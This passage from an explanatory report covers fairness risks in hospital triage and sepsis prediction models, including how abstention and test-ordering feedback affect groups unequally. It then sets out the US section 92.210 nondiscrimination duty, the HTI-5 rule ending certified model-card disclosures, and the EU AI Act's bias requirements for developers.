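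This matters for fairness because models often abstain more for small groups. Even if clinicians react to the message the same way for every group, they will see it more often for patients in the group with more abstentions, who may have more missed diagnoses as a result. An audit that counts every abstention as a safe handover to a doctor would not detect this. The experiment used written cases and an artificially accurate way of choosing which predictions to hide, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

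A sepsis model may rate a patient as low-risk because doctors have ordered few tests, and the low score may then lead them to delay further tests that could correct it. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes this as a theoretical risk. If it occurs, it would do most harm to groups whom doctors already test less.

To study these effects, a hospital needs to record the score, whether the model flagged the patient or abstained, what staff did and how quickly. It can then compare each step between groups. In the two-group example, this would show that the gap came from how staff responded to the flags, so changing the model's threshold would be the wrong fix.

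### The federal rule against discrimination

In the United States, the main rule on biased triage models is section 92.210 of the regulations under the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits health programs that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patient care. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines these tools broadly enough to include both AI and paper flowcharts.

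Hospitals must also make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify any such tools that use one of the listed traits as an input, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. These duties took effect in May 2025. What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and resources.

The rule does not require any particular statistical test or any comparison of escalation rates, and it does not treat a non-significant result as proof that a hospital has complied. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so hospitals can miss some. The cost-based software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a search for models with race as an input would not have found it. The general prohibition on discrimination would still apply to how a hospital used such software.

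The listed traits only partly match those in the Alzheimer's fairness table. Both include gender and race. The table also includes education and APOE genotype, which are not listed traits, though education could matter indirectly where it differs between racial groups. Age is a listed trait and an input to the Triage Model, but the table has no row for it.

A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

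### The end of the model-card requirement

Hospitals will soon have less information to help them meet this duty. Since January 2025, certified health record software that supplies a predictive tool has had to show users a set of 31 facts about it, often called a model card. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule issued in October and known as HTI-5, removes that requirement. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, with a few provisions following on January 1, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

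The model card covered the tool's purpose, the patients it was meant for, its training data and its known limits. It also included information relevant to bias, such as whether race was an input, how well the training data represented different groups, and how fair the tool's results were in testing. Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to keep this information up to date or meet the certification program's requirements for managing the tools' risks.

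ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the requirement discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. Nonalgorithmic adds that the Food and Drug Administration does not review many of the tools in health record software.

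A vendor's model card can't replace a local audit, since a model may perform differently on another hospital's patients. But a model's inputs, label and training data often determine which biases to look for, and a hospital can't easily infer them from the model's output. Of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 80% had at least one from their record software vendor. After December 28, these hospitals will have to ask for such details themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends making disclosure a condition of the purchase contract and requesting the details again with every update. Large hospital systems will probably find this easier than independent hospitals, which already evaluate fewer of their models.

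The European Union places more of the duty on developers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024 and being introduced in stages, classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Like the American rule, the Act does not specify a statistical test or a maximum acceptable difference between groups.
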